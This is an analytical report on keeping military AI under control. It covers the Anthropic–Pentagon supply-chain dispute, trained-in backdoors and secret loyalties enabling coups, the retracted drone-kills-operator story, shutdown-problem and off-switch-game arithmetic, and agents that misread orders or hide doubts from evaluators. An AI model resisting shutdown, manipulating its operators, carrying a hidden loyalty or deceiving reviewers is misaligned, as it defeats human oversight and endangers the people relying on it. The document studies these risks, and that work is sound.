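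Anthropic can respond to the factual claims against it. The main refusals in the California record involved the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial model, and Anthropic helped fix the problem. The dispute over the operation began when an Anthropic executive made a remark to another contractor. Before the Pentagon acted, Amodei told it that the company had no objection to that use.

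Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented. She argued that "otherwise manipulate" covers only subversive or deceptive acts, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce" (National Law Review, *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban*). She thought Congress meant to stop sabotage by foreign adversaries and did not have in mind a US company that openly builds in safety restrictions (MeriTalk, *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation*). She warned that under the majority's reading, a contractor must accept the secretary's terms or risk being officially labelled a threat to national security.

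The two rulings can stand together because they concern different laws, and the Pentagon can go on excluding Claude. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the panel had turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that covers nearly every contractor (CNA's *Anthropic seeks rehearing of case over Pentagon's security risk branding*). The government opposed the request on 18 November (Foretek 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before*, expects the court to grant it, because the court has reversed three major rulings that favoured the government since 2018. The court had not announced a decision by early December.

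### How good the security argument is

The government is right that a developer can influence a model it no longer controls. The backdoor experiments described earlier show that training can give a model behaviour that ordinary tests miss. If a hidden restriction affects one in 1,000 of the tasks a unit needs, a tester who tries 300 tasks at random has a 74% chance of missing it.

Depending on future models makes this worse. Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026) reports that Katsas thought it hardly mattered whether the court considered the current model or the next one, because AI would be "totally different" in three months. An army that replaces its model several times a year trusts the supplier again each time, much as an F-35 owner does with each new set of mission data.

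Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, defends the government's position on operational grounds. He accepts that a company may decline military business, but argues that a supplier that reserves control over lawful uses leaves commanders unsure what a critical system will do. This concern is reasonable even when the supplier announces its limits openly, because it can be unclear what counts as "lethal autonomous warfare", as the earlier example of the swarm and the scattered tanks showed. Anthropic also trains Claude on general principles, not only specific prohibitions, and nobody can list in advance every request those principles might lead it to refuse.

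But all this applies to every developer of large models, including those that accept "all lawful uses". A company that wanted to hide a restriction would be unlikely to announce it and negotiate over it for months. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026) notes that the court found it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory push updates. National Law Review points out that, by that test, any company that can update its software or cut off a customer who doesn't pay might be a supply chain risk. The test identifies a real form of access but does little to distinguish dangerous suppliers from safe ones.

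The Pentagon feared a weapon that would not fire when ordered, while Anthropic feared one that would fire at the wrong target because Claude was not reliable enough. If Anthropic is right about Claude, the limit on autonomous warfare protects US troops as well as other people, and the Pentagon would need a similar limit whoever supplied the software. If Anthropic is wrong, the limit deprives the Pentagon of a useful weapon. Testing the model on realistic targeting tasks could settle much of this disagreement, but neither court had such results.

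### What a contract can secure

NSPM-11, the White House memorandum that defines controllability and steerability, also bars any company or adversary from disabling or materially modifying a system without the federal government's knowledge and approval.

When the supplier is a company, a contract can provide much of the protection. It can require the supplier to give notice before any change, hand over a complete copy of the software, allow independent tests, and keep providing support for a period after the relationship ends. These terms work best against a supplier that is honest but disagrees with its customer. Anthropic offered several times to help the Pentagon move to another vendor, and a contract can guarantee that kind of orderly exit.

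The clause still leaves gaps. Withholding parts or mission data may not count as disabling a weapon. A restriction trained into a model before delivery does not modify the delivered system, so the clause may not cover the danger that the appeals court accepted. It also protects only the US government. Allies that buy American weapons have no similar assurance against the US government, and a contract with a US company would not help them much if US law barred the company from fulfilling it.

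An adversary will ignore a contract clause, so an owner needs technical separation to keep one out. The owner can run the software on its own disconnected computers and require its own signature on every update as well as the supplier's. It can also stockpile parts and learn to produce its own mission data. Outsiders then can't stop the weapon quickly, and someone who steals the supplier's key can't install an update with that key alone. But separation delays repairs. If the supplier finds a flaw that an enemy can exploit, a weapon that accepts updates only after two months of inspection stays vulnerable for those two months. Separation also doesn't remove anything harmful that was in the equipment on delivery, such as the explosives hidden in the pagers Hezbollah bought.

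Buying from several suppliers, another common suggestion, makes a force harder to shut down but easier to infiltrate, unless the products check each other before any of them can fire. Suppose each of two suppliers independently has a 10% chance of cutting off service in a crisis. The chance that both do so is only 1%. But if the 10% is instead the chance that a supplier has planted something harmful, the chance that at least one of the two has done so is 19%. These figures assume that the suppliers are independent, which two American suppliers are not if the customer is European and is worried about the US government.

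### Forces loyal to one person

NSPM-11 relies on the federal government to approve changes, which offers little protection if the danger comes from the people who run the government. A state's own side includes its population, and a ruler or general who turns the army on them may have weapons that work perfectly and respond to every command.

Until now, an insider who wanted to turn weapons against their own side has needed other people's help. In August 1991, Soviet hardliners tried to seize power and planned to storm the Russian parliament building, but commanders of elite units refused to attack, and the coup collapsed within three days. Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a report for the research group Forethought, that AI could remove the need for such help because machines could do the work of people who might refuse.

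If an illegal order needs the cooperation of n people and each independently refuses with probability p, the chance that all of them comply is (1 − p)ⁿ. If p is 5%, the chance is 0.6% for an order that needs 100 people. If machines reduce the number to five, it rises to 77%. Real refusals are not independent, since people watch what others do, and a commander can often replace someone who refuses.

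Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to such a coup. A head of state might openly order military AI that answers to him personally. Someone inside an AI company might give its models a secret loyalty to one person, which would remain after the army bought them. If those models helped build later ones, they could pass the loyalty on. A small group might keep the most capable AI to itself and use it to plan a takeover or break into military systems. Davidson and colleagues note that the loyal force need not be large, because a few battalions have sometimes been enough to seize a capital.

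One objection is that no army is close to this. Uncrewed weapons still need people to arm, launch and repair them. That is a good reason to doubt that such a coup could happen soon, but it is less reassuring over a decade, particularly if the need for speed pushes armies to automate, as the Pentagon's targeting doctrine suggests.

Another objection is that soldiers' consent was never much protection. In 1989 Major General Xu Qinxian refused to lead his troops against protesters in Beijing. The Chinese army replaced him, later imprisoned him, and carried out the crackdown anyway. The political scientist Naunihal Singh argues that a coup succeeds mainly when soldiers come to expect it to succeed, whatever the balance of firepower. Under Singh's theory, robots could still matter even though they have no expectations to influence, because a visible force that certainly will not defect could convince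 everyone else that resistance is hopeless.

Secret loyalties may also be harder to plant and easier to find than the report suggests. In a 2025 exercise at Anthropic, researchers trained a model to pursue a hidden objective and asked four teams to discover it. Three succeeded, and the fourth was the only one without access to the model's internal workings and training data. This suggests that inspection can work if inspectors get the access the successful teams had, though a conspirator would try harder to conceal the objective than the researchers did.

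Davidson and colleagues want military AI to follow the law and refuse to help with a coup. They also want armies to buy from several developers so that one hidden loyalty cannot affect every system. A machine could be more dependable than a frightened conscript at refusing illegal orders. But a supplier that can train a machine to refuse those orders can also train it to refuse others without the government's agreement, or to be loyal to the supplier. The Pentagon's objection to Anthropic also applies to this safeguard, though "all lawful uses" would still leave room for a machine that refuses unlawful ones.

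If a legislature approved a public list of orders that military AI must refuse, and its own experts could inspect each model for anything not on the list, the country would not have to trust the supplier or the commander alone. The inspections would have to happen before the army received the weapons, because a legislature surrounded by machines loyal to someone else could not insist on them.

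## AI agents that misread or resist orders

A supplier who hides a restriction in a model, or a conspirator who gives it a secret loyalty, intends the weapon to behave that way. Software might also turn on its own side without anyone intending it, because doing so serves the goal its developers gave it. The best-known example describes an experiment that never took place.

### The drone that attacked its operator

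In May 2023 Colonel Tucker Hamilton, the US Air Force's chief of AI test and operations, spoke at a Royal Aeronautical Society conference in London. Vice's *AI Controlled Drone Goes Rogue Kills Human Operator in USAF Simulated Test* quotes the society's account of his talk. Hamilton described training a drone in simulation to find and destroy surface-to-air missile sites. The drone earned points for each site it destroyed, but a human operator had the final say and sometimes told it not to attack. Hamilton said the drone killed the operator "because that person was keeping it from accomplishing its objective". After the trainers took points away for killing the operator, he said, it destroyed the communication tower that carried the operator's orders.

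The society published a correction on 2 June. Hamilton said he had misspoken and that the story was a thought experiment from outside the military. The Air Force denied running any such simulation. Full Fact's *The US Air Force has denied that an AI-powered drone ‘attacked’ operators* (2023) found no evidence that the events happened and could not trace who devised the thought experiment. Hamilton still said nobody would need to run the experiment to see that the outcome was plausible.

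Suppose a drone gets 10 points for each site it destroys, finds ten sites, and has an operator who forbids three of the attacks. It scores 70 if it obeys and 100 if nobody can stop it, so it gains 30 points by silencing the operator. With a 50-point penalty for killing the operator, doing so would lower its score, but it would still gain 30 points by destroying the communications tower that relays the operator's orders. The trainers could penalize that too, but they would then have to think of everything else that might keep an order from arriving.

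The result depends on what the drone does when it receives no reply from the operator. In Hamilton's version, it treats silence as permission to attack. If the drone scored only for attacks that the operator had approved, killing the operator would cut its score from 70 to zero, and it would have a reason to protect the tower. But jamming would then stop every attack.

Wood (2023), in *Rise of the Machines or Just a Routine Test?*, argued that the story, even if true, would have been no reason to abandon such weapons. Testers are supposed to find this kind of behaviour, and a drone that fired on its operator would fail the review that the Pentagon's directive requires. If every bad result led to calls for a ban, developers would learn to hide bad results. He is probably right about that, but testers can find only the behaviour their simulation allows, so they cannot find out that a drone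 would attack a tower if the simulation doesn't contain one.

### The shutdown problem

An obvious repair is to pay the drone for accepting a veto. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, examined how large such a payment would have to be. They imagined an AI agent with a shutdown button and set five requirements:

- The agent shuts down when somebody presses the button.
- It does not try to prevent anyone from pressing it.
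- It does not press the button itself or provoke anyone else into pressing it.
- Any new agents it builds also obey shutdown commands.
- Otherwise, it does its job.

They knew of no design that met all five requirements. The second and third conflict because an agent that maximises a score will compare the score it expects if the button is pressed with the score it expects if it is not.

Suppose a completed mission is worth 10 points and a shutdown is worth c, and that operators press the button in 30% of missions. If the agent leaves them alone, it expects

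0.7 × 10 + 0.3c.

Now suppose that for a cost of 1 point, taken off the value of the mission, it can mislead them into pressing the button only 10% of the time. It then expects

0.9 × 9 + 0.1c,

which is more whenever c is below 5.5. For the same cost it could instead alarm them into pressing the button half the time, and that pays whenever c is above 12.5. Between those figures, it does best by leaving the operators alone. But if interference costs only 0.1, the safe range shrinks to between 9.55 and 10.25. The payment for shutting down must therefore nearly match the value of carrying on, which is hard to arrange for a weapon because the value of a mission changes as the battle does.

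Rewarding an agent too much for shutting down may be worse than rewarding it too little. Soares and colleagues point out that such an agent, if it cannot press the shutdown button itself, might deliberately do something harmful so that its operators press it. *The Law of Stop* (2026) describes a proposal that deliberately makes shutdown an AI's main goal. A weak system could not reach that goal and would do its assigned work instead, while one strong enough to escape its containment would switch itself off. This seems a poor design for a weapon, because the weapon could quickly get itself switched off by firing on its own side.

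If an agent values being shut down exactly as much as continuing, it has no reason to interfere with its shutdown button, but also no reason to keep the button working. This matters for military equipment because enemy fire could damage the button.

Soares and colleagues also reject the method in Hamilton's story, which is to penalize each kind of misconduct. An agent that still gains from avoiding shutdown will look for a way to do it that the penalties do not cover. They compare adding penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element. They would rather build an agent that never has an incentive to avoid shutdown.

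Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that the incentive is as general as this argument suggests. Staying switched on helps with almost any single goal, but an agent may have several, and one of them may be to respect what people want. He makes a similar point about theorems by the philosopher Elliott Thornley, which imply that many agents would try to get the shutdown button pressed or keep it from being pressed. The theorems assume that an agent cares only about results, not about whether it interfered with the button to get them. Thorstad gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found in the street but drops it when he asks. An agent could similarly prefer to finish its mission but prefer to stop once someone tells it to.

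Soares and colleagues could reply that a dislike of interfering is only another penalty, with gaps of its own. It is unclear how far that reply applies to language models, which do not maximise one explicit score, although training by reward may push them some way towards doing so. The theorems also pose a problem for buyers. According to *The Law of Stop*, traits such as patience and the ability to discriminate among options can strengthen the incentive to manipulate the button, and a commander would want both in a planning system.

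Programming a basic agent to stop at the press of a button is easy. It becomes difficult only when the agent can consider disabling the button or deceiving the person who might press it.

### Why an uncertain machine should defer

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) instead treats the veto as information. It models a robot that tries to do what a human wants but is unsure what that is. The robot can act at once, switch itself off, or propose the action and let the human decide. If the human judges well, the robot learns from a veto that the action would have been a mistake, so asking first helps it achieve its own goal.

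*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) uses a simple version of the game in which the machine's action is good with probability p and bad otherwise. Suppose a good action is worth +1, a bad one −1 and switching off 0. If p is 0.6, acting at once is worth 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2 on average. If the machine defers to a human who always judges correctly, only the good actions go ahead, so the average is 0.6.

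In general, acting is worth 2p − 1. If the human makes the wrong decision with probability e, whether the action is good or bad, deferring is worth

p(1 − e) − (1 − p)e = p − e.

| Machine's confidence that the attack is right | Acts at once | Defers to a perfect judge | Defers to a judge who errs 10% of the time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.50 |
| 80% | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.70 |
| 90% | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.80 |
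| 99% | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.89 |
| 100% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.90 |

With a perfect judge, the gain from deferring is 1 − p, which falls to zero when the machine is certain. With a fallible judge, the gain is 1 − p − e, so a machine that already leans towards attacking should defer only if the human's error rate is lower than the machine's own estimated chance of being wrong. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) reaches a compatible result in a more elaborate model, in which a machine overseen by a human who makes mistakes will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain.

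Whether the machine consults the judge in the last column depends on its confidence, which may have little to do with its accuracy. A machine that is 99% confident but right only 60% of the time will not consult the judge, so it will actually earn 0.2 per decision when it could have earned 0.5.

The harm done by each mistake also matters, and with weapons the two are rarely equally harmful. Suppose the penalty for striking friendly troops is 10 instead of 1. A machine that is 95% confident, with a judge who errs 10% of the time, scores 0.45 by acting and about 0.8 by deferring. With equal penalties, acting would have scored higher. Designers can therefore make a machine more likely to defer by weighting fratricide heavily, though at 99.9% confidence even a weight of 10 is not enough.

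When a missile is seconds away from a Phalanx gun, stopping to ask a human may remove nearly all the value of the shot, so a machine that took this loss into account would fire without asking.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the game's limits. They note that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not show its passenger an off switch. A person who approves whatever the screen recommends, as the Patriot crews tended to, provides no information either, so deferring to that person is no better than acting. The game also assumes that the machine can get information only from the human. A drone has cameras, so in some circumstances it might do better to disable the switch, fly closer and decide for itself.

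Designers can't avoid these problems by making the machine as unsure as possible. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that a robot is less useful when it is more uncertain than the evidence warrants, and that the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from.

Soares and colleagues had already objected that uncertainty is not enough if the programmers have described the goal wrongly. Their example is an AI that has to maximise people's inner satisfaction. It might be unsure whether opiates or stimulants work better and study the question, but it would still resist anyone who tried to stop it from drugging people. In a weapon, the equivalent would be software that is unsure which vehicles are enemy vehicles but certain that destroying enemy vehicles is always good. If an operator cancelled an attack because a ceasefire had begun, the software would have no way to take that reason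 into account.

### Orders that an agent misreads

An agent can attack the wrong people while following an order exactly. Suppose an officer tells an agent in charge of several drones to stop anything that crosses a bridge before dawn. The officer means enemy vehicles and has forgotten that a friendly patrol is due back across it at four. A lieutenant would probably have heard about the patrol or asked. The agent has only the order and whatever else it can look up, so it could attack the patrol.

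*The Controllability Trap* (2026), which proposes rules for governing military AI agents, lists six kinds of failure that it links to agents' abilities. One is this gap between what an operator means and what an agent understands. The paper argues that the gap has no counterpart in traditional automation. This is true in that a Patriot battery does not interpret English, but the officer who ordered Patriot launchers to ready in 2003 also got a result he did not intend.

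Correcting an agent may be harder than correcting a missile battery. Agents make new plans when circumstances change, and an agent may plan around a correction as it would around any other change. If an officer tells it not to use a certain drone against a building, it may send a different drone. An agent may also have evidence that seems to outweigh the correction. If it has tracked a truck for six hours and classified it as hostile, it may trust that record over a single message from an operator, who has only a few seconds and can't examine the record. Sometimes the agent will be right, which makes it harder to decide how much weight it should give such a message.

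Several agents can make this worse. If one agent reports a probable enemy column and a second raises its own estimate because of that report, the first may take the second's estimate as confirmation. Each update is reasonable by itself, but the group grows more certain without any new evidence. A simpler form of this problem occurred when two Patriot batteries agreed on a missile that did not exist.

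Training can also lead an agent to misread its orders. Project Ploughshares' *Agentic warfare and the role of the human* warns that an agent trained on a stand-in for the real aim may ignore unusual situations or learn to deceive the people who evaluate it. If developers reward a planning agent for every target that officers approve, it may learn to leave out doubts that would make an officer hesitate.

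### Obedience to whom

The off-switch game assumes that the person at the switch is the one the machine is supposed to serve, which may be false for a weapon. A machine that obeys whoever controls its command channel will also obey a hijacker. If the machine judges its orders instead, it might refuse the hijacker, but it may also refuse its owner.

People have the same problem with soldiers and generally want them to use some judgment. *R-HTN* (2026), which describes planning software that can depart from a user's commands, mentions guide dogs that refuse to lead their owners into danger and disciplined soldiers who refuse to commit crimes against humanity. Two writers at the US Army War College have proposed "disciplined initiative" (a justified departure from orders in pursuit of a larger aim) as a benchmark for autonomous weapons. Wood observes that Hamilton's imaginary drone was trying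 to meet this benchmark but plainly failed.

Good authentication weakens the case for a machine that judges whether to obey its orders, because the value of that judgment depends largely on how often orders are forged. Suppose one order in 10,000 comes from an intruder, and obeying it does 100 times as much harm as refusing a genuine order. A machine that detects 90% of forged orders then does more good than harm as long as it refuses fewer than about 0.9% of genuine ones (0.0001 × 0.9 × 100). If better authentication cuts forgeries to one order in a million, that limit falls to about 0.009%, or one genuine order in 11,000.

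Authentication does not remove the case altogether, because it proves only that an order carries the right key. An intruder may have stolen the key, and a general planning a coup already has a valid one. The order may also be genuine but mistaken, as when a tired officer enters the coordinates of a friendly position. *The Controllability Trap* describes an attack in which the command is authentic but an enemy has manipulated how the agent interprets it, for example with planted text. If the order is to fire once a village is empty, a false report that everyone has left does as much damage as a forged order.

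A machine's refusals can also go wrong. *Artificial Intelligent Disobedience* (2025) uses the example of HAL 9000, the computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which endangers its crew because it has to obey them and also keep the mission secret from them. A drone ordered to stay off the radio and to report before every attack could face a milder version of this conflict. The paper adds that a refusal is real disobedience from the user's point of view even if the developer designed it. A platoon whose drone will not attack cannot quickly tell whether the drone has detected a forged order, is following its maker's policy or has broken down.

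Designers can ease this tension somewhat by making orders to stop easier to give than orders to attack. A forged order to stop usually wastes only the weapon, but an order to attack can require both authentication and the machine's own checks. The machine could then cancel an attack on its own judgment, but never start one or override an order to stop. Hamilton's drone broke this rule when it treated a veto as an obstacle. The arrangement works less well for air defence, where a failure to fire can also kill the crew.

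*R-HTN* describes software that refuses an order that would break its rules, then looks for another way to achieve what the user wanted within those rules. That is helpful in a game or an office, but a weapon that did this could carry out an attack in a form nobody ordered. Stopping to ask seems safer when there is time.

### How much the recent evidence matters for weapons

In tests, some frontier AI models have acted outside the bounds set for them, and Thorstad shows that how often they do so varies widely between models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* (Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues, December 2026) reports that overseeing AI agents is getting harder, in some respects faster than the institute expected.

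This arguably has little to do with weapons. The autonomous weapons in service are mostly narrow systems, such as the loitering munitions, anti-radiation missiles and Phalanx that Wood lists. Such a weapon can hit a friend by mistake, but it has no model of its operator and cannot plan to evade one. Thorstad adds that the tests of resistance to shutdown are few and involved no serious harm, and that clearer instructions removed much of the resistance. This is encouraging for orders that an army can write carefully in advance, but less so for orders improvised over a poor connection.

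Armies are now buying AI agents. In June 2026 the Pentagon announced Agent Network, a set of AI agents that continuously scan intelligence and operational systems and present commanders with options "within seconds". The Department of War's *DOW Unleashes 'Agent Network' to Transform AI-Enabled Battle Management and Targeting* states that the network does not select or strike targets by itself and that commanders remain in charge of every decision. Palantir, whose software underlies the Maven system, is one of the main contractors. By September, more than 100,000 personnel were using Maven, according to Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*.

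Staff are also building their own agents. CDAO (2026), the Pentagon's digital and AI office, reported that users had deployed hundreds of thousands of agents in the first six months of GenAI.mil, the department's general AI platform. Most of these presumably do office work unconnected to weapons. Still, in Defense One's *Agentic-AI tools aim to give US commanders new target options ‘within seconds’* (2026), an intelligence security official says that tracking how every agent performs is a major challenge, and the article adds that governing all of them will be nearly impossible.

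An agent in a planning network could harm its own side mainly through what it tells people, since it controls no weapons itself. If it offers 200 targets a day and an officer spends three minutes on each, checking them takes ten hours. An officer with less time will check less, so human review will catch fewer of the agent's mistakes. As Chin and colleagues argue, people can lose control because of AI far below superintelligence.

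The second reading seems more important for the next few years, although it does not make Hamilton's story likely. For the story to happen, a system would need a goal that a veto blocks, enough understanding to identify the operator as the obstacle, and a way to reach the operator or the link. Today's autonomous weapons could reach either one, but they lack that understanding. Planning agents may understand enough, but they cannot act on it unless somebody lets them send orders to weapons.

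Commanders who want faster decisions will be tempted to make that connection. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026 holds that the risks of moving too slowly outweigh those of "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not quite pursue the intended goals. CNAS (2026) quotes that judgment but expects alignment to matter more as models improve. It argues that the main limit on military AI will shift from what the systems can do to whether anyone can trust them.

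## Locks, limits and tests that keep a weapon under control

Engineers had to decide how far to trust a weapon long before AI. American nuclear weapon designers followed what they called the always/never requirement, which meant that a weapon must always work when the president authorises its use and must never explode otherwise. The two halves conflict because nearly every device that blocks an unauthorised explosion can also malfunction and block an authorised one.

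A single accident can defeat most of a weapon's safeguards at once. In January 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, and dropped two hydrogen bombs. The breakup pulled out the same safety pins that a crew would have pulled to release a bomb on purpose, so one of the bombs went through most of its arming sequence as it fell. A government engineer who reviewed the case in 1969 concluded that a single low-voltage switch had prevented an explosion.

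### How a permissive action link works

Officials also worried that someone might seize a weapon or use it without permission. In late 1960, members of Congress's atomic energy committee toured NATO bases in Europe. The physicist Harold Agnew, who went with them, said they saw allied aircraft loaded with American nuclear bombs and guarded by a lone young American sentry. The sentry could hardly have stopped a determined pilot, or Soviet troops who overran the base.

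The remedy was the permissive action link, a coded lock that blocks the arming or launch of a nuclear weapon until someone enters the right code. President Kennedy ordered these locks for American nuclear weapons in Europe in June 1962. The earliest were simple combination locks. Later types sit deep inside the weapon and work in several ways:

- The code keeps out anyone who doesn't know it. A four-digit code has 10,000 possible values, so a thief who could try one every ten seconds would get through them all in about 28 hours. The most recent type has 12 digits.
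- A limit on tries stops the thief from working through the list. If the limit were ten, the chance of guessing a four-digit code would be 0.1%, and the chance of guessing a 12-digit code would be one in 100 billion.
- Some weapons disable themselves if an intruder tries to cut around the lock. They wreck their own components without a nuclear explosion, and only a factory can restore them.

Separate devices deal with accidents like the one at Goldsboro. A modern weapon arms only after it receives a specific pattern of signals that a short circuit is very unlikely to produce. Sensors in a missile warhead check that the warhead has gone through launch, free fall and re-entry in the right order. Designers also make some essential parts fragile, so that in a fire they fail before the safety devices do and the weapon no longer works.

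If a weapon's lock limits the number of tries, anyone who can reach the keypad can disable the weapon by entering wrong codes. The lock also checks only the code, so it doesn't protect against a person who holds the code legitimately and gives a disastrous order.

### The Minuteman codes

The armed forces resisted the locks because commanders valued their independence and feared that a broken lock or a missing code would leave them with useless weapons in a crisis. Kennedy's order covered only Europe, and locks spread slowly to the rest of the arsenal. In 1974 the defense secretary found that some short-range weapons still lacked them, and the Navy did not finish installing its locks until the mid-1990s.

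Bruce Blair, a Minuteman missile launch officer in the 1970s and later a scholar of nuclear policy, said the Air Force had bypassed the locks on those missiles by setting every code to eight zeros. By his account, until 1977 crews had to confirm the zeros as part of their launch checklist.

The Air Force rejected Blair's account in an answer to Congress that became public in 2014. But it said only that nobody had ever used a code of eight zeros to enable a Minuteman, which could be true even if Blair was right about how the codes were set. His account is specific and he did the job himself, but there is little other evidence for it.

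Even if Blair was right, the zeros would not have let one officer start a war, because a launch required two officers to turn their keys together and a crew in another control centre to do the same. But the crews would not have needed a secret code from higher up. An owner who cares much more about "always" than "never" can therefore defeat a good lock without altering its mechanism.

### What three locks are worth

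Suppose each lock wrongly opens 1% of the time when someone without authority tries it, and wrongly stays shut 1% of the time when the order is genuine. If a weapon has n independent locks and all of them must open, then

chance of unauthorised use = 0.01ⁿ

chance of failure when authorised = 1 − 0.99ⁿ.

Three locks reduce the chance of unauthorised use to one in a million per attempt, but authorised use then fails about 3% of the time. A commander can compensate by sending a second weapon, since both would fail only about 0.09% of the time. However, extra weapons make unauthorised use more likely. If an intruder could make one attempt on each of 1,000 weapons, the chance of unlocking at least one would be about one in 1,000.

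This result depends on the locks failing independently. Suppose there is also a 0.1% chance that a shared flaw, such as a stolen master key or a crash like the one at Goldsboro, opens all of them at once:

| Locks | Unauthorised use, independent locks | Unauthorised use, with the shared flaw | Failure when authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 in 100 | 1 in 91 | 1.0% |
| 2 | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 910 | 2.0% |
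| 3 | 1 in 1 million | 1 in 1,000 | 3.0% |
| 5 | 1 in 10 billion | 1 in 1,000 | 4.9% |

The shared flaw makes three locks about 1,000 times worse than a calculation that ignores it would suggest. Adding two more locks gives almost no extra protection and makes the weapon less dependable. The money would be better spent on finding the flaw or replacing one lock with a different kind.

A designer can also let the weapon work when any two of three locks open. Blocking authorised use or allowing unauthorised use then takes two locks failing together, which happens about 0.03% of the time. Compared with requiring all three locks to open, this cuts failures in authorised use from 3% to 0.03%, but raises the chance of unauthorised use 300-fold from one in a million. That would be a bad trade-off for a nuclear weapon, but it might be a good one for an interceptor that has to stop a missile in the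 next ten seconds.

### Safeguards on autonomous weapons

The closest counterpart to a nuclear code is an authenticated order. The order should also expire, because an enemy who records a genuine command to attack a village could otherwise retransmit it after friendly troops have moved in. An army can require two officers with separate keys to sign an attack order, as with the Minuteman crews.

Systems that identify friendly aircraft use similar cryptography. A radar sends an aircraft a number that changes every time, and the aircraft's transponder combines the number with a secret key and returns the result. The radar makes the same calculation and compares the answers. An enemy cannot reuse a recorded reply, because the next number will be different. If the enemy captures working equipment, the key inside works only until the next scheduled key change.

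With coded identification, a friendly aircraft loses its protection if its reply never reaches the radar, as a British Tornado did in 2003. A missing code has the opposite effect on a nuclear weapon, which stays locked. A weapon that attacked only after finding positive evidence of an enemy would be safer, but enemies don't transmit codes to identify themselves.

Replying to an identification signal can also be dangerous. In the Second World War, British bomber crews left their identification sets on over Germany because they wrongly believed that this disrupted searchlights. German stations learned to trigger the sets and track the bombers. Most trucks and people on the ground carry no transponder, so a drone hunting vehicles usually can't identify friendly ones this way.

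Limits on area and duration don't require the weapon to recognise anyone. A drone that flies at 100 kilometres an hour and carries half an hour of fuel cannot strike anything more than 50 kilometres away, whatever has gone wrong with its software. A boundary on a digital map can be much tighter, but it depends on an accurate estimate of the drone's position. If a false satellite signal shifts that estimate by ten kilometres, the boundary effectively moves by the same distance. Designers can combine the two by keeping the warhead unarmed until the drone's clock and inertial sensors both indicate that it has flown far enough.

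Self-destruction limits how long a weapon stays dangerous. The mines that US forces scatter from aircraft and artillery blow themselves up after a set period, between four hours and 15 days. If the self-destruct mechanism fails, the battery runs down within about four months and the mine can no longer fire. The battery running down is the more dependable safeguard because it doesn't require any mechanism to work.

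Human approval acts as another lock only if the person has information that the software lacks. An officer who sees only the icon that the software displays will repeat its mistakes instead of stopping them.

A remote off switch is also a way in for an enemy, as any radio link is. The designer has to decide what silence means:

- The weapon can carry on unless it receives an order to stop. A jammer can then keep the owner from stopping it.
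- The weapon can stop unless it keeps receiving permission to continue. A jammer can then stop it at any time.

Stopping when jammed is the safer choice for a drone hunting deep in enemy territory, but a poor one for the guns defending a ship, since an enemy would jam them just before attacking. Each weapon in a fleet also needs its own key, because anyone who steals a shared key can switch off every weapon when the army needs them. Pakistani officials feared that American nuclear locks might contain a hidden switch that could disable their weapons in this way.

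### What a test can prove

Tests can show that a failure is rare. They can't show that it is impossible. If a weapon fails with probability p on each trial, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The usual 95% upper bound is the value of p that brings this chance down to 5%:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n.

If the true rate were any higher, testers would have seen at least one failure more than 95% of the time.

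US officials have reported testing about 67,000 self-destructing mines, none of which stayed live past its time limit. If that is right, the 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 3/67,000, or about 0.0045% (one mine in 22,000). A single failure would have raised the bound to about 0.007%. Few weapons have a comparable test record. At $100,000 a trial, testing a drone 67,000 times would cost $6.7 billion.

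If 0.0045% of the roughly 118,000 mines that US forces used in the 1991 Gulf War had stayed live too long, about five live ones would have been left behind. Yet a contractor that cleared one part of Kuwait after the war reportedly found well over a thousand unexploded American mines of these types. Both figures may be right, because a mine that fails to blow itself up can still go dead when its battery runs out, and it would then pass a test of whether it stayed live too long. But a soldier who finds one cannot tell that it is dead, so clearance teams have to treat it as live. Mines that land hard after falling from a jet may also fail in ways that careful trials don't reproduce.

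The bound applies only if the weapon meets the same mix of conditions in use as in testing. Suppose a fault appears only under one combination of light, terrain and target that comes up once in every 10,000 trials. A campaign of 3,000 trials will probably miss it, and the testers could correctly report an average failure rate below 0.1%. An enemy who discovers the combination can arrange it every time, raising the failure rate in those engagements to 100%.

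Software updates cause a similar problem. The mines kept the same design for years, so results from their trials could be combined. A drone whose recognition software changes every month is in some respects a new weapon every month, and testing each version 3,000 times would take 36,000 trials a year. Simulation makes that many trials practical, but the bound then applies only to the simulated drone under simulated conditions.

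Hiring people to attack the weapon is a better way to look for faults that an enemy would exploit, but no simple formula turns the result into a probability. If a skilled team fails to fool a weapon in three months, the army learns that fooling it is hard for that team. An enemy at war will have more time, more people and perhaps a captured copy of the weapon.

### What the Pentagon's directive requires

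The 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 makes most of these ideas mandatory. The Department of Defense requires tests showing that a weapon works against "adaptive adversaries taking realistic and practicable countermeasures". Testers must also look for behaviour that emerges unexpectedly and check that safety features still work after software changes. These rules apply however the department buys the weapon, including as a rushed prototype.

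The directive requires a weapon to finish each attack within a time, an area and other limits that match what its commander intended. If it can't, it must end the attack or get further input from an operator. This is close to the safer default for an off switch, but the directive lets designers decide how a weapon with no link should recognise that it has gone outside its limits.

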